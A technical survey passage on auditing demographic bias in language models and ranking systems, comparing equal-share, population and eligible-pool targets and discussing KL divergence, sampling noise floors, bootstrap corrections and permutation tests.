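The same model was either much better or much worse than an even split, depending on the method. In a simpler test, the researchers told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to H and T were far from the correct values, even though the prompt had given them.

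Occhipinti and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters, so some of the error they found in instruction-tuned models may come from this method. Their mode accuracy test reduces this concern because it ignores how concentrated the probabilities are. The test does not show whether a Black profile would also make a model's written percentages worse. That would be worth testing before anyone applies the result to systems that use written percentages.

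Human answers can improve the predictions as well as test them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that simple supervision brought models closer to demographic groups' survey answers across datasets, models and ways of obtaining the distribution. Corrections made this way can go out of date as opinions change, so they need new survey data from time to time. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting raters from the groups concerned.

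## Gender, politics and jobs in generated text: equal shares or real statistics as the reference

When a language model writes a hundred stories about nurses, an auditor can count how many of the nurses are women. Either gender is acceptable in any one story, and there are no raters' answers to match, so the auditor has to choose a target for the mix. The usual targets are equal shares, population statistics and the mix of groups among eligible people. KL divergence then measures how far the generated mix is from the target, rather than how much two groups' scores differ.

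### Two targets for 225 occupations

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as any departure from a desired distribution, and measured it against two. They took 225 occupations from US labour statistics. Women hold at most 30% of the jobs in 90 of them, at least 70% in another 90, and between 45% and 55% in the other 45. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how well a model predicts sentences such as "he works as a carpenter" and "she works as a carpenter", using 11 pairs of gendered words. They converted the results into shares of men and women that add up to 100%. If $d_g$ is the desired share of gender $g$ and $m_g$ is the model's share, the bias score for an occupation is

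$$\tfrac12 \sum_g d_g \ln \frac{d_g}{m_g}.$$

This is half the usual KL divergence, because they average the terms for men and women instead of adding them. The table gives the mean score over 45 test occupations for five autoregressive models, the kind that write text one word after another:

| Model | Equal shares | Real shares | Real, mostly male jobs | Real, mostly female jobs | Real, balanced jobs |
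|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 | 0.199 | 0.108 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0009 | 0.118 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.002 | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.001 |

Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that these models have no bias when the reference is equal shares and notable bias when it is real statistics. The second result follows almost entirely from the first. If a model gives every occupation an even split, its distance from the real shares depends only on the labour market. For dental assistants, 92% of whom are women, any such model scores 0.21. This explains why models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters all score about 0.12, which is roughly what choosing gender at random would score.

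The even split may come from how the researchers measured it. They used each sentence's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the sentence and is normally averaged over its words. If a model assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" in an eight-word sentence, averaging reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.09, or shares of 52% and 48%.

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested two of the same models by asking for a worker's gender 100 times per occupation and counting the answers. They measured the average gap between the model's share of women and the target:

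| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence loss, score against equal shares | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| Sentence loss, score against real US shares | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Answers, gap from equal shares | 36 points | 31 points |
| Answers, gap from real US shares | 13 points | 13 points |

Both models almost exactly match equal shares and are far from real statistics under the first method, but they are much closer to real statistics than to equal shares under the second. The studies cover different occupations, but that can hardly explain such a large reversal. Counting answers is the better guide to what users will see.

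Shrestha and Srinivasan also retrained models towards each target, using different occupations for training and testing. This makes real shares the harder target, because a model can learn to produce equal shares from any set of jobs, but to match real shares it needs information about the gender split in occupations missing from its training examples. In BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words, retraining for equal shares cut the score from 0.096 to 0.0004, and retraining for real shares cut it from 0.136 to 0.045. The two smaller Llama models already produced equal shares, so the researchers retrained them only for real ones, and their scores fell from 0.123 to 0.057 and from 0.118 to 0.051. Neither Llama model lost much of its general ability.

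### Invented people and their politics

A model can also be tested for differences between groups without any target. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested four models with and without one. They asked the models to invent profiles of people, including their politics and religion, and either stated each person's sex, race or age or hinted at it with a name. They define stereotype bias as a consistent association between a group and a trait, such as men and conservatism, and deviation bias as a difference between the invented people and real-world data.

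The table shows how many people were conservative when the prompt stated their sex, with 50 profiles per group. The paper does not print the real-world shares beside these results, but its effect sizes imply them:

| Conservative | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world reference (approximate) | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 70% | 18% |

GPT-4o-mini described every one of these men and women as liberal. The divergence between its men and women is therefore zero, as Galactica's was between racial groups in the previous section, but both groups are far from the real statistics. Command R+ described men as conservative more often than women, with a gap of 52 points, compared with about 3 in the reference. But chance could explain the difference between its share of conservative women and the real one, so an auditor who checked only women against that figure would find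 nothing wrong. With names instead of stated sex, Command R+ described 24.6% of men and 4.4% of women as conservative, a smaller gap in the same direction.

Neither comparison can replace the other. A model can give both groups equal shares that differ from the real statistics, and a model that matches the statistics for both groups reproduces any real gap between them. Both kinds of bias can therefore be zero only when a trait is equally common in both groups; otherwise, removing one creates the other.

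A model that treats groups identically can also be further from the real distribution for one of them. GPT-4o-mini's profiles were all liberal, but only about 26% of men and 39% of women in the reference are, so the KL divergence of the profiles from the reference is about 1.35 for men and 0.94 for women. The KL divergence of the reference from the profiles is infinite for both groups, because the reference includes conservatives and the model produced none.

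The result for politics does not hold for other traits or groups. Given only a name, GPT-4o-mini described 54% of men and 86% of women as Christian. Llama 3.1 70B described nearly all men and women as liberal, but every baby boomer as conservative. Wang and colleagues treat the real-world data as a description and say that reproducing it may not be desirable.

### The case for equal shares

Supporters of equal shares argue that a model should not favour any group, whatever the history behind current statistics. If most engineers in the training data are men because employers used to turn women away, a model that matches that ratio reproduces the effect of that exclusion in its text. Jiang and colleagues give educational texts as a case where a developer may want all genders represented equally. An auditor can also use equal shares for an occupation or a country that has no reliable statistics.

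The equal-shares target depends on the list of groups, however. Researchers nearly always use two gender categories because the official statistics do, but they disagree about which racial categories to use. Jiang and colleagues use five from US statistics, one of which is Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, so under equal shares a fifth of all workers should belong to that group and a fifth should be white. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) uses four (Black, white, Asian and Hispanic), so a quarter of workers should be white. A model that satisfied one of these audits would fail the other, and neither list is a better basis for defining equal shares.

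Shan and Mueller used the real distribution from US labour statistics as the reference when their models matched occupations with levels of education, rather than equal shares, which would imply that a fifth of cashiers should have a doctorate. They consider race and gender causally irrelevant to a person's occupation but education sometimes relevant. This rule is sensible, but it requires a judgement about each trait before any measurement starts.

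### The case for population statistics

Supporters of using real statistics as the reference want a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of equality. Shrestha and Srinivasan add that a model which contradicts the facts misleads its users, and that an even split can be harmful in medicine because many diseases are more common in one sex or age group.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, compared a fact-based criterion with two others. They gave models sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a secretary and a construction worker. The model could choose either worker or answer "unknown". For each occupation, they took the difference between how often the model chose it for one gender and how often for the other. They measured imbalance as the average size of this difference. To measure alignment with reality,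 they plotted the differences against the occupations' real gender shares and took the slope of the line. A slope of 2 means perfect alignment, because the differences run from −1 to 1 while the shares run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Imbalance (0 = balanced) | Answered "unknown" | Slope (2 = real shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.07 | 49% | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.27 | 6% | 0.92 |
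| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.24 | 17% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.1% | 2.10 |

GPT-4o mini is the most biased of the four by the first measure and the least biased by the last. The best argument for using both measures is in the middle rows, where Llama 2 13B and Qwen2 have nearly the same imbalance, but Llama leans towards the stereotypes and Qwen2 leans against them. Ko and colleagues suspect that Qwen2's developers overcorrected.

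Ko and colleagues also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable answer from a mostly female occupation, a mostly male one and "not sure". People chose "not sure" only about a quarter of the time, and their choices had a slope of 1.41. Ko and colleagues conclude that people prefer answers in line with real demographics. The survey supports a narrower claim, that people don't mind a likely guess about one person, because the researchers did not ask what mix people would want in a hundred stories.

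The difference matters because a model that always makes the best guess about a person's gender doesn't reproduce the real mix. If 80% of the people in a job are men, the best guess for each of them is "man", so the model produces 100% men. The slope can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every occupation's difference doesn't change it.

Official figures are an imperfect reference because the shares change from year to year, and all the studies here rely mainly on US data. Shrestha and Srinivasan warn that real distributions often reflect systemic inequality, and that developers should justify using them in each case. Labour statistics show who holds a job now, which may differ from who is qualified for it.

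### The eligible pool at LinkedIn

Recruiters deal with that difference by comparing a shortlist with the people who could have been on it. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a ranking system that LinkedIn built on this idea. The framework accepts any target, including a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, but the paper's main example takes its target from the qualified candidates for a search.

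Suppose 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified, and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. A group's skew is the logarithm of its share of the results divided by its share of the pool, which is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for women. (The paper gives −0.3 for men, which is the base-10 logarithm.) The KL divergence of the results from the pool is the average of the two skews, weighted by the groups' shares of the results, or 0.09. If the reference is equal shares instead of the pool, the divergence is 0.19.

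Recruiters rarely read to the end of a list, so the order matters as well. The researchers therefore calculate the divergence for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and give more weight to the early positions:

$$NDKL = \frac1Z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{KL(D_i \,\|\, D)}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the mix of groups in the top $i$ results and $D$ is the target. If the target is equal shares, a list of two men followed by two women scores 0.45, and so does a list of two women followed by two men. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show which group is disadvantaged, and recommend using skew to identify it.

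A score of zero is also impossible in this example, because a list cut off after the first name is always 100% one gender. Even a list that alternates between men and women scores 0.28 with four names and about 0.04 with a hundred. Dividing by $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1 but doesn't bring the lowest possible score down to zero. An auditor should therefore compare a list with the best possible list of the same length rather than with zero.

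LinkedIn used the targets to reorder its results. At each position $k$, the simplest version of the method checks whether any group has fewer candidates than its target share times $k$, rounded down. If so, it adds the best remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it adds the best remaining candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum. In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in business metrics. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users of its recruiting product.

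A year later Vasudevan and Kenthapadi allowed for targets that match neither the pool nor the population. For example, the training set for a face recognition system may need to over-represent minority groups so that the system works equally well for them.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred each candidate's gender and race. Minority groups were under-represented near the top in many searches, and some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others'. The researchers could not see whether LinkedIn still used the 2019 method, and their demographic labels contain errors, so these results do not show that the method failed. By then LinkedIn had described a broader approach, in which it prefers corrections that don't use demographic data and alerts recruiters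 when a group is under-represented in their results, though the researchers never saw such an alert.

Behzad and colleagues also point out that some disparities near the top may be impossible to remove. LinkedIn's rule, for example, rounds each group's minimum down to a whole number, so a group that makes up 5% of the pool has a minimum of zero for the first 19 positions. A list can therefore satisfy the rule without showing anyone from that group until position 20.

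Supporters of using the eligible pool as the reference can argue that it only requires an employer to treat the available candidates alike, since matching the pool's mix means selecting the same proportion of each group. Its weakness is that someone has to define the pool. LinkedIn's software first retrieves candidates who match a search and then ranks them, and the 2019 method takes its targets from the retrieved candidates. If 40% of suitable people are women but only 20% of those retrieved are, a list with 20% women matches its target exactly. The list's divergence from the mix of suitable people is 0.09, but an audit of the ranking alone would miss this gap.

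### Predicting and deciding

The right reference can also change with the question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications but from different demographic groups. One prompt asked who was likely to get a job, a flat or a lighter sentence, and another asked who should. A model can reasonably predict different outcomes where discrimination exists, but the benchmark's standard for who should get them is equal treatment. The paper calls the match between answer and question "normative–descriptive calibration" and measures it as the share of equal answers to "who should" minus the share of equal answers to "who is likely".

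Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, +0.55. On average across six fields, it treated the pair equally in 79% of decisions and 24% of predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it also gave nearly every pair equal predictions. When a pair differed by race, it predicted different outcomes only 2% of the time, compared with 82% for Opus. An audit of decisions alone could not distinguish a model that treats people equally only when asked to decide from one that does so on every question.

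The scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed a model's average by up to 0.46. For jobs and housing, the decision prompt told models to select one person, and all six models favoured whoever came first, as in the résumé tests. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to +0.02.

The benchmark does not check whether predictions are accurate. A model that predicts the white candidate will win every time scores the same as one that estimates the real advantage correctly, and telling them apart would require population statistics. Bhargava and colleagues also acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested standard for decisions, since supporters of affirmative action may want the disadvantaged candidate to win a tie.

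### What a KL of 0.07 means

Even after an auditor has chosen a target distribution, there is no natural scale for judging whether the KL divergence from it is large or small. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness benchmarks, uses KL divergence to measure how well each benchmark represents the population. It calls a divergence of 0.07 for religion "moderate" in one dataset, where Christians make up 44% of the dataset and 63% of the population. It calls a divergence of 0.16 for occupations in another dataset, WinoBias, "relatively high", but gives no rule for either label.

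Very different situations can produce a KL of 0.07:

| Situation | Share in the target | Share in the data | KL, data first | KL, target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians in the religion example | 63% | 44% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A small group at three times its share | 5% | 15% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| A group that is missing entirely | 7% | 0% | 0.07 | infinite |

Most people would not give these three cases the same label. Readers can judge each case for themselves only if they know the shares, not just the KL divergence.

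KL divergence stays low even when a small group is seriously under-represented. Zhang and colleagues mention that Indigenous people make up less than 2% of the identities in BBQ, a set of questions for detecting stereotypes, and about 5% of the US population. If their share of BBQ is exactly 2% and the other groups are in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.01. This would presumably count as low on the survey's scale, though the group's share of BBQ is less than half its share of the population.

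The choice of target affects how much a small group counts. When the target is the first argument of KL divergence, the result is 0.06 if a group that should be 25% of the data appears at half that share, but 0.004 if the group should be 2%.

A high value is not necessarily a fault either. WinoBias includes 40 occupations in equal numbers to test each equally, while the labour market has far more teachers than tailors. This deliberate choice produces the value of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise caution only when applying WinoBias results to real use.

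### Dividing by the maximum

One common remedy is to divide KL by its largest possible value. With the data first, the maximum occurs when all the data belong to the rarest group in the target:

$$KL_{\max} = \ln \frac{1}{\text{smallest target share}}$$

The KL divergence from equal shares among $K$ groups is at most $\ln K$, or 0.69 for two genders and 3.69 for 40 occupations. Dividing each divergence by its maximum puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps an auditor compare traits with different numbers of categories.

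Normalized KL is still hard to interpret because it grows roughly with the square of the gap. A mix of 60% men and 40% women is 10 points away from equal shares, a fifth of the largest possible gap, but its KL is 0.02, only 3% of the maximum. Normalized KL also doesn't show which group is overrepresented, and it can't be computed when the target is the first argument, because KL then has no maximum.

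With population statistics, the normalized result depends on how finely the auditor divides the groups. If the religion example has only two categories, Christians and everyone else, the maximum is ln(1/0.37) = 0.99 and 0.07 becomes 7%. If the list includes a religion with 1% of the population, the maximum is 4.6 and 0.07 becomes less than 2%. The rarest occupations in WinoBias have less than 1% of workers in the real data, so its "relatively high" 0.16 is under 4% of the maximum. Normalizing can therefore reverse the order of the "moderate" and "relatively high" results, depending on the categories.

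Other researchers, such as Shan and Mueller, who switch off parts of a model to reduce stereotypes, divide by the starting value and report a percentage change. In one of their examples, the divergence for occupations falls by 6%. Near the target, this means the gap itself shrinks by only about 3%. Percentages are also unstable when the starting value is tiny. In Shrestha and Srinivasan's retraining, the smallest Llama's score for balanced occupations rose by 255%, but only from 0.001 to 0.004.

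With two or three groups, an auditor can avoid all this by printing each group's share next to its target. With 40 occupations, a single number is more useful, but it still needs a list of the largest gaps beside it.

### Making a model follow the target

Choosing a target does not mean that a model will follow it. Jiang and colleagues tried to make four models from the Llama and Qwen families produce a chosen mix over repeated requests. The table gives the average gap between the share of women and the target for US occupations, in percentage points:

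| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, real shares | Llama 3.1 8B, equal shares | Qwen2.5 7B, real shares | Qwen2.5 7B, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 13 | 36 | 13 | 31 |
| Prompt states the target percentages | 23 | 24 | 23 | 41 |
| Prompt says to follow real statistics | 21 | – | 20 | – |
| Training on examples in the right proportions | 15 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Preference training | 15 | 50 | 18 | 50 |
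| Jiang and colleagues' method | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Across all their tests, which also covered UK occupations, race and the tone of the text, stating the percentages increased the average error in every model. A likely reason is that the model handles each request separately. If a prompt includes "90% men" and asks for one worker, "man" is the best single guess, so the model gives that answer every time instead of 90% of the time. The biased-coin test in the previous section showed the same confusion between the best single guess and the right mix of answers, since models had the right odds but did not reproduce them.

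Preference training, which rewards a model for giving one answer over another, did even worse. A gap of 50 points from equal shares means the model always named the same gender for a given occupation. Jiang and colleagues explain that this training pushes a model towards a single best response. Even without it, models tended to exaggerate real differences. Women are 21% of US software developers, but they made up 8% of the answers from a model without preference training and none after it.

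Their own method teaches the model to begin with a hidden marker for one gender, chosen with the target probability, and then to write text that fits the marker. It works well for short answers, but it hardly helped with gender when the task was a story about a worker's day. Qwen2.5 7B was 38 points from equal shares both before and after. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions to produce a given mix more reliably.

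A simpler way for a developer to get a particular mix is to have ordinary software draw the worker's gender at random, with the right probabilities, and specify it in the prompt. The auditor can then check the draws against the target exactly, and use the generated stories to look for differences in how the model portrays women and men.

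## Small groups in census data: when sampling noise looks like bias

An auditor usually has only a sample of scores, and the smaller a group is, the more its measured distribution can differ from the true one by chance. The Adult census data contain 48,842 people, plenty for comparing men with women. But Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) note in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. With groups this small, a model that treats everyone alike can look biased.

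### Why measured gaps are too large on average

Suppose a model selects exactly 80% of every group, and an auditor checks 50 people from each. The standard error of each measured rate is 5.7 percentage points. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 13 points on average with five groups, and they will differ by nearly 30 with 100 groups, although the true difference is zero.

Lum and colleagues examined six summaries of the differences between many groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people in up to 150 groups, all six were too high on average. A random error is as likely to lower a group's rate as to raise it, but an absolute or squared difference counts both as disparity. For the variance, they derive the exact size of the bias:

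$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for group $k$. The correction estimates the last term and subtracts it. For 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 80%, the measured variance averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. Subtracting this gives an average of zero, which is the true variance between the groups.

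The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. If an auditor divides the same people into 15 equal age groups and 40 equal language groups, the language groups are smaller, so the model will seem less fair by language even if the true differences are the same.

### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Auditors often use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a result is. They resample their data with replacement, recalculate the measure each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a summary of group differences, this increases the bias from sampling noise, because the original sample already contains random errors and each resample adds more. In the example, the variance between groups in the bootstrap samples averages about 0.0063, twice the original bias, so subtracting 0.0032 is no longer enough.

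Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of noise from each bootstrap sample. If $Y^*$ is a group's rate in that sample and $n$ is its size, the amount to average over groups and subtract is

$$\frac{2Y^*(1-Y^*)}{n} - \frac{Y^*(1-Y^*)}{n^2}.$$

They tested this "double correction" on 100 simulated groups, with 1,000 repetitions. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

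| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, true differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, true differences | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a model on 70% of the Adult data and tested it on the rest, with 87.3% accuracy. They compared five racial groups and eight age groups. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people. Under the ordinary intervals, the true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the model identifies) appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so neither difference was significant. This rate is especially noisy because only the high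 earners in each group count towards it.

The corrected result does not prove that the model identifies high earners equally well in every group, because an interval that includes zero can also include large differences. But the uncorrected result was not good evidence of a disparity. A variance cannot be negative, and noise keeps it above zero in nearly every bootstrap sample, so the interval would exclude zero even for a perfectly fair model. Bootstrap intervals for KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance have the same problem.

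The correction subtracts nothing for groups of one person, even though they have the most noise. The measured rate in such a group is either 0 or 1, so $Y^*(1-Y^*)$ is zero.

### The noise floor of KL divergence

KL divergence has the same upward bias. Suppose two groups have identical true distributions over $K$ bins, and the auditor samples $n$ people from one and $m$ from the other. For small differences between the measured shares $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$,

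$$KL \approx \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(\hat p_i - \hat q_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

Chance alone makes the squared difference in bin $i$ equal to $p_i(1-p_i)(1/n + 1/m)$ on average. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves $(1-p_i)(1/n+1/m)$, and because the shares $p_i$ add up to 1, the sum over all bins is $(K-1)(1/n+1/m)$. The expected divergence is therefore

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right).$$

The noise floor is the divergence to expect from sampling alone. With 10 bins and groups of 50 and 1,000 people, it is about 0.09, the same divergence that a true mean gap of 0.43 standard deviations would produce between two bell curves of equal spread. With 1,000 people in each group, it is 0.009.

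The approximation requires well-filled bins, and a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five people in each. Fifty people in ten equal bins just meet that minimum. The formula also assumes that every score comes from a different person. If the true distributions differ, the bias can be larger, particularly when the first group often receives scores that are rare in the second.

Other measures have noise floors too. These are approximate averages for two groups with identical distributions, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the first three measures use ten bins:

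| Measure | Groups of 50 and 1,000 | Groups of 1,000 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Total variation distance | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Mean gap, ignoring its sign | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Mean gap, with its sign | 0 | 0 |

Sampling errors in a signed mean gap are equally likely to go in either direction, so they average out over repeated samples, but not if an auditor drops the sign. Even then, for groups of 50 and 1,000 with no true difference, the unsigned gap averages only 0.12 standard deviations, far less than the 0.43 that the KL divergence seems to imply. KL is noisier because it responds to chance differences in the whole shape of the distribution, and a distribution split into ten bins can differ in nine independent ways.

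### Empty bins

KL is infinite when a bin is empty in the second sample but not in the first, and the noise floor formula ignores this case. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) note in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that this can always happen by chance, so the expected value of the simple estimate is also infinite.

They also prove that no estimator works for every pair of distributions, however large the samples are. Suppose half of one group fails a test, while the failure rate in the other is either one in a million or one in a trillion. Either way, a sample of 1,000 people from the second group will almost certainly contain no failures. But the true divergence is 6.2 if the rate is one in a million and 13.1 if it is one in a trillion.

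The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a constant $c$ to every count in the second group. If $N_i$ of its $m$ members are in bin $i$, the smoothed share is

$$\hat q_i = \frac{N_i + c}{m + Kc}.$$

Smoothing makes the result finite, but the result can depend heavily on $c$. Suppose 5% of the first group and none of the 50 people in the second are in the top one of ten bins. That bin then contributes the following amount to the divergence:

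| Constant added to each bin | Contribution of the top bin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.0000000001 | 1.20 |

Programmers sometimes add a tiny constant just to prevent an error, and here that produces by far the largest divergence. A constant of 1 has the opposite drawback, because it adds ten imaginary people to a group of 50. An audit that reports KL should state the constant and show whether a different one changes the conclusion. Bu and colleagues find that their smoothed estimate is reliable only if the first sample is much larger than the number of bins, and the second is much larger than the number of bins times the highest ratio between the groups' true shares in any bin. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing.

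### Bin width and the MADD measure

The number of bins also affects the score. *Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric* studies this for models that predict whether students will pass a course. MADD, short for Model Absolute Density Distance, sorts the predicted probabilities into equal bins and adds up the absolute differences between the groups' shares:

$$\text{MADD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat p_k - \hat q_k|$$

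This is the density area used for the census models, calculated from bins instead of smooth curves, so it also ranges from 0 to 2. It is always 0 with a single bin. As the bins become extremely narrow, it approaches 2 even if the true distributions are identical, because hardly any two people share a bin.

The researchers simulated 10,000 students in each of two groups with clearly different scores. The error grew quickly once bins were wider than about 0.1, so they advise against using fewer than ten. The score was stable at about 1.19 for widths between 0.007 and 0.040, or roughly 25 to 140 bins. They provide an algorithm that searches for such a stable range, and a formula for the approximate upper limit of the best width:

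$$\left(\frac{\sqrt n + \sqrt m}{\sqrt{nm}}\right)^{2/3}$$

For two groups of 10,000, this gives a bin width of 0.074. For groups of 50 and 1,000, it gives 0.31, or about three bins, far fewer than the recommended minimum of ten. With a group of 50, no bin width is both narrow enough to show the shape of the distribution and wide enough to keep the noise low.

They conclude that MADD also suits small datasets, because its error was only 0.08 with about 400 students in total. But the true distance in that simulation was large. If two groups of 200 have identical distributions spread evenly over the scale, MADD averages about 0.24 with ten bins and more than 0.5 with 45.

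On real data from two courses at the Open University in Britain, bin width made little difference. The researchers compared 12 scores per course, one for each combination of four models and three student characteristics, with earlier results that used a fixed width of 0.01. In one course, seven scores were identical and the other five changed by 0.026 on average. In the other course, six were identical and the other six changed by 0.07. Most of the unchanged scores came from models that output only a few different probabilities, which fall into separate bins at almost any width.

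A stable score can still contain a lot of noise. In the first course's test data, about 140 of 1,590 students had declared a disability. If their scores and everyone else's were spread evenly over the scale with no true difference, noise alone would give a MADD of about 0.7 at a width of 0.01. The logistic regression model scored 1.57 for disability, well above that level, but the decision tree scored 0.65. The tree's noise floor is probably much lower than 0.7 because it outputs so few different probabilities. An auditor therefore has to estimate the noise floor separately for each model.

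### Finding the noise floor by shuffling

A permutation test does this without any formula. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe the procedure, which for a divergence works as follows:

1. Calculate the divergence between the two real groups.
2. Put everyone's scores together and reassign the group labels at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
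3. Recalculate the divergence with the same bins and smoothing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Compare the real divergence with the shuffled ones.

The average of the shuffled divergences is the noise floor. If fewer than 5% of them are as large as the observed divergence, the difference is significant at the usual level. With ten bins and groups of 50 and 1,000, the KL divergence would have to exceed about 0.18, twice the noise floor, to be significant.

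The shuffling test is exact for testing whether two distributions are identical. DiCiccio and colleagues warn that it can mislead an auditor who wants to know only whether the averages are equal, because shuffling also mixes the groups' spreads. Suppose the averages are equal, but the group of 50 has one and a half times the standard deviation of the group of 1,000. A shuffling test of the mean gap would then give a significant result about 17% of the time instead of 5%. DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by dividing the gap by a standard error that uses each group's own spread, both for the real groups and after every shuffle. To compare people with the same outcome, as in the COMPAS dispute, they shuffle labels separately among those who had the outcome and those who did not.

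When groups differ only in their averages, a test of whole distributions is less likely to detect the difference than a test of averages. With groups of 50 and 1,000, a test of averages would detect a true gap of 0.4 standard deviations about 80% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for a KL test with ten bins.

*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) found a similar weakness in ABROCA, a measure popular in education research. An ROC curve shows how a model's rates of correct and false alarms change with the cut-off, and ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. Simulations in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) showed that this area can be large by chance, even when the model is equally accurate for both groups. Borchers therefore used a shuffling test. With 500 people in each group, it detected bias at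 least 80% of the time only if the groups' AUCs (the areas under their ROC curves) differed by 0.1 or more. When one group made up 90% of the data, the test often missed a difference of 0.1 even with 2,000 people. Many published findings of no bias may therefore reflect small samples.

### A classifier that guesses the group

An auditor can also train a classifier to predict people's group from their scores and test it on people who were not in the training data. If the distributions are identical, the classifier's AUC will average 0.5. Chance can push it below 0.5 as well as above, so the result has no upward bias. The method needs no bins and can detect differences in shape. In the five-point example with equal averages, the best classifier would predict group B for scores of 1 and 5 and have an AUC of 0.74.

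*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* applies this test to estimates of how much each input contributed to a model's predictions. This can reveal that a model reaches similar scores for two groups in different ways.

The choice of classifier can affect the result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examines a related method that turns a classifier's predicted probabilities into a fairness score. On three datasets, the independence scores from two versions of logistic regression had rank correlations of 0.1, −0.58 and −0.67, so on two of the datasets one version tended to give high scores where the other gave low ones. An auditor should choose the classifier before seeing the results and use a shuffling test to judge whether the AUC is significantly above 0.5.

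### Intervals for very small groups

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, show how badly standard intervals can fail in the Adult data. For each group, they compared the share that a model predicted to earn more than $50,000 with the share among everyone else. The table gives 95% intervals for the difference in percentage points:

| Group | People | Standard interval | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
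|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
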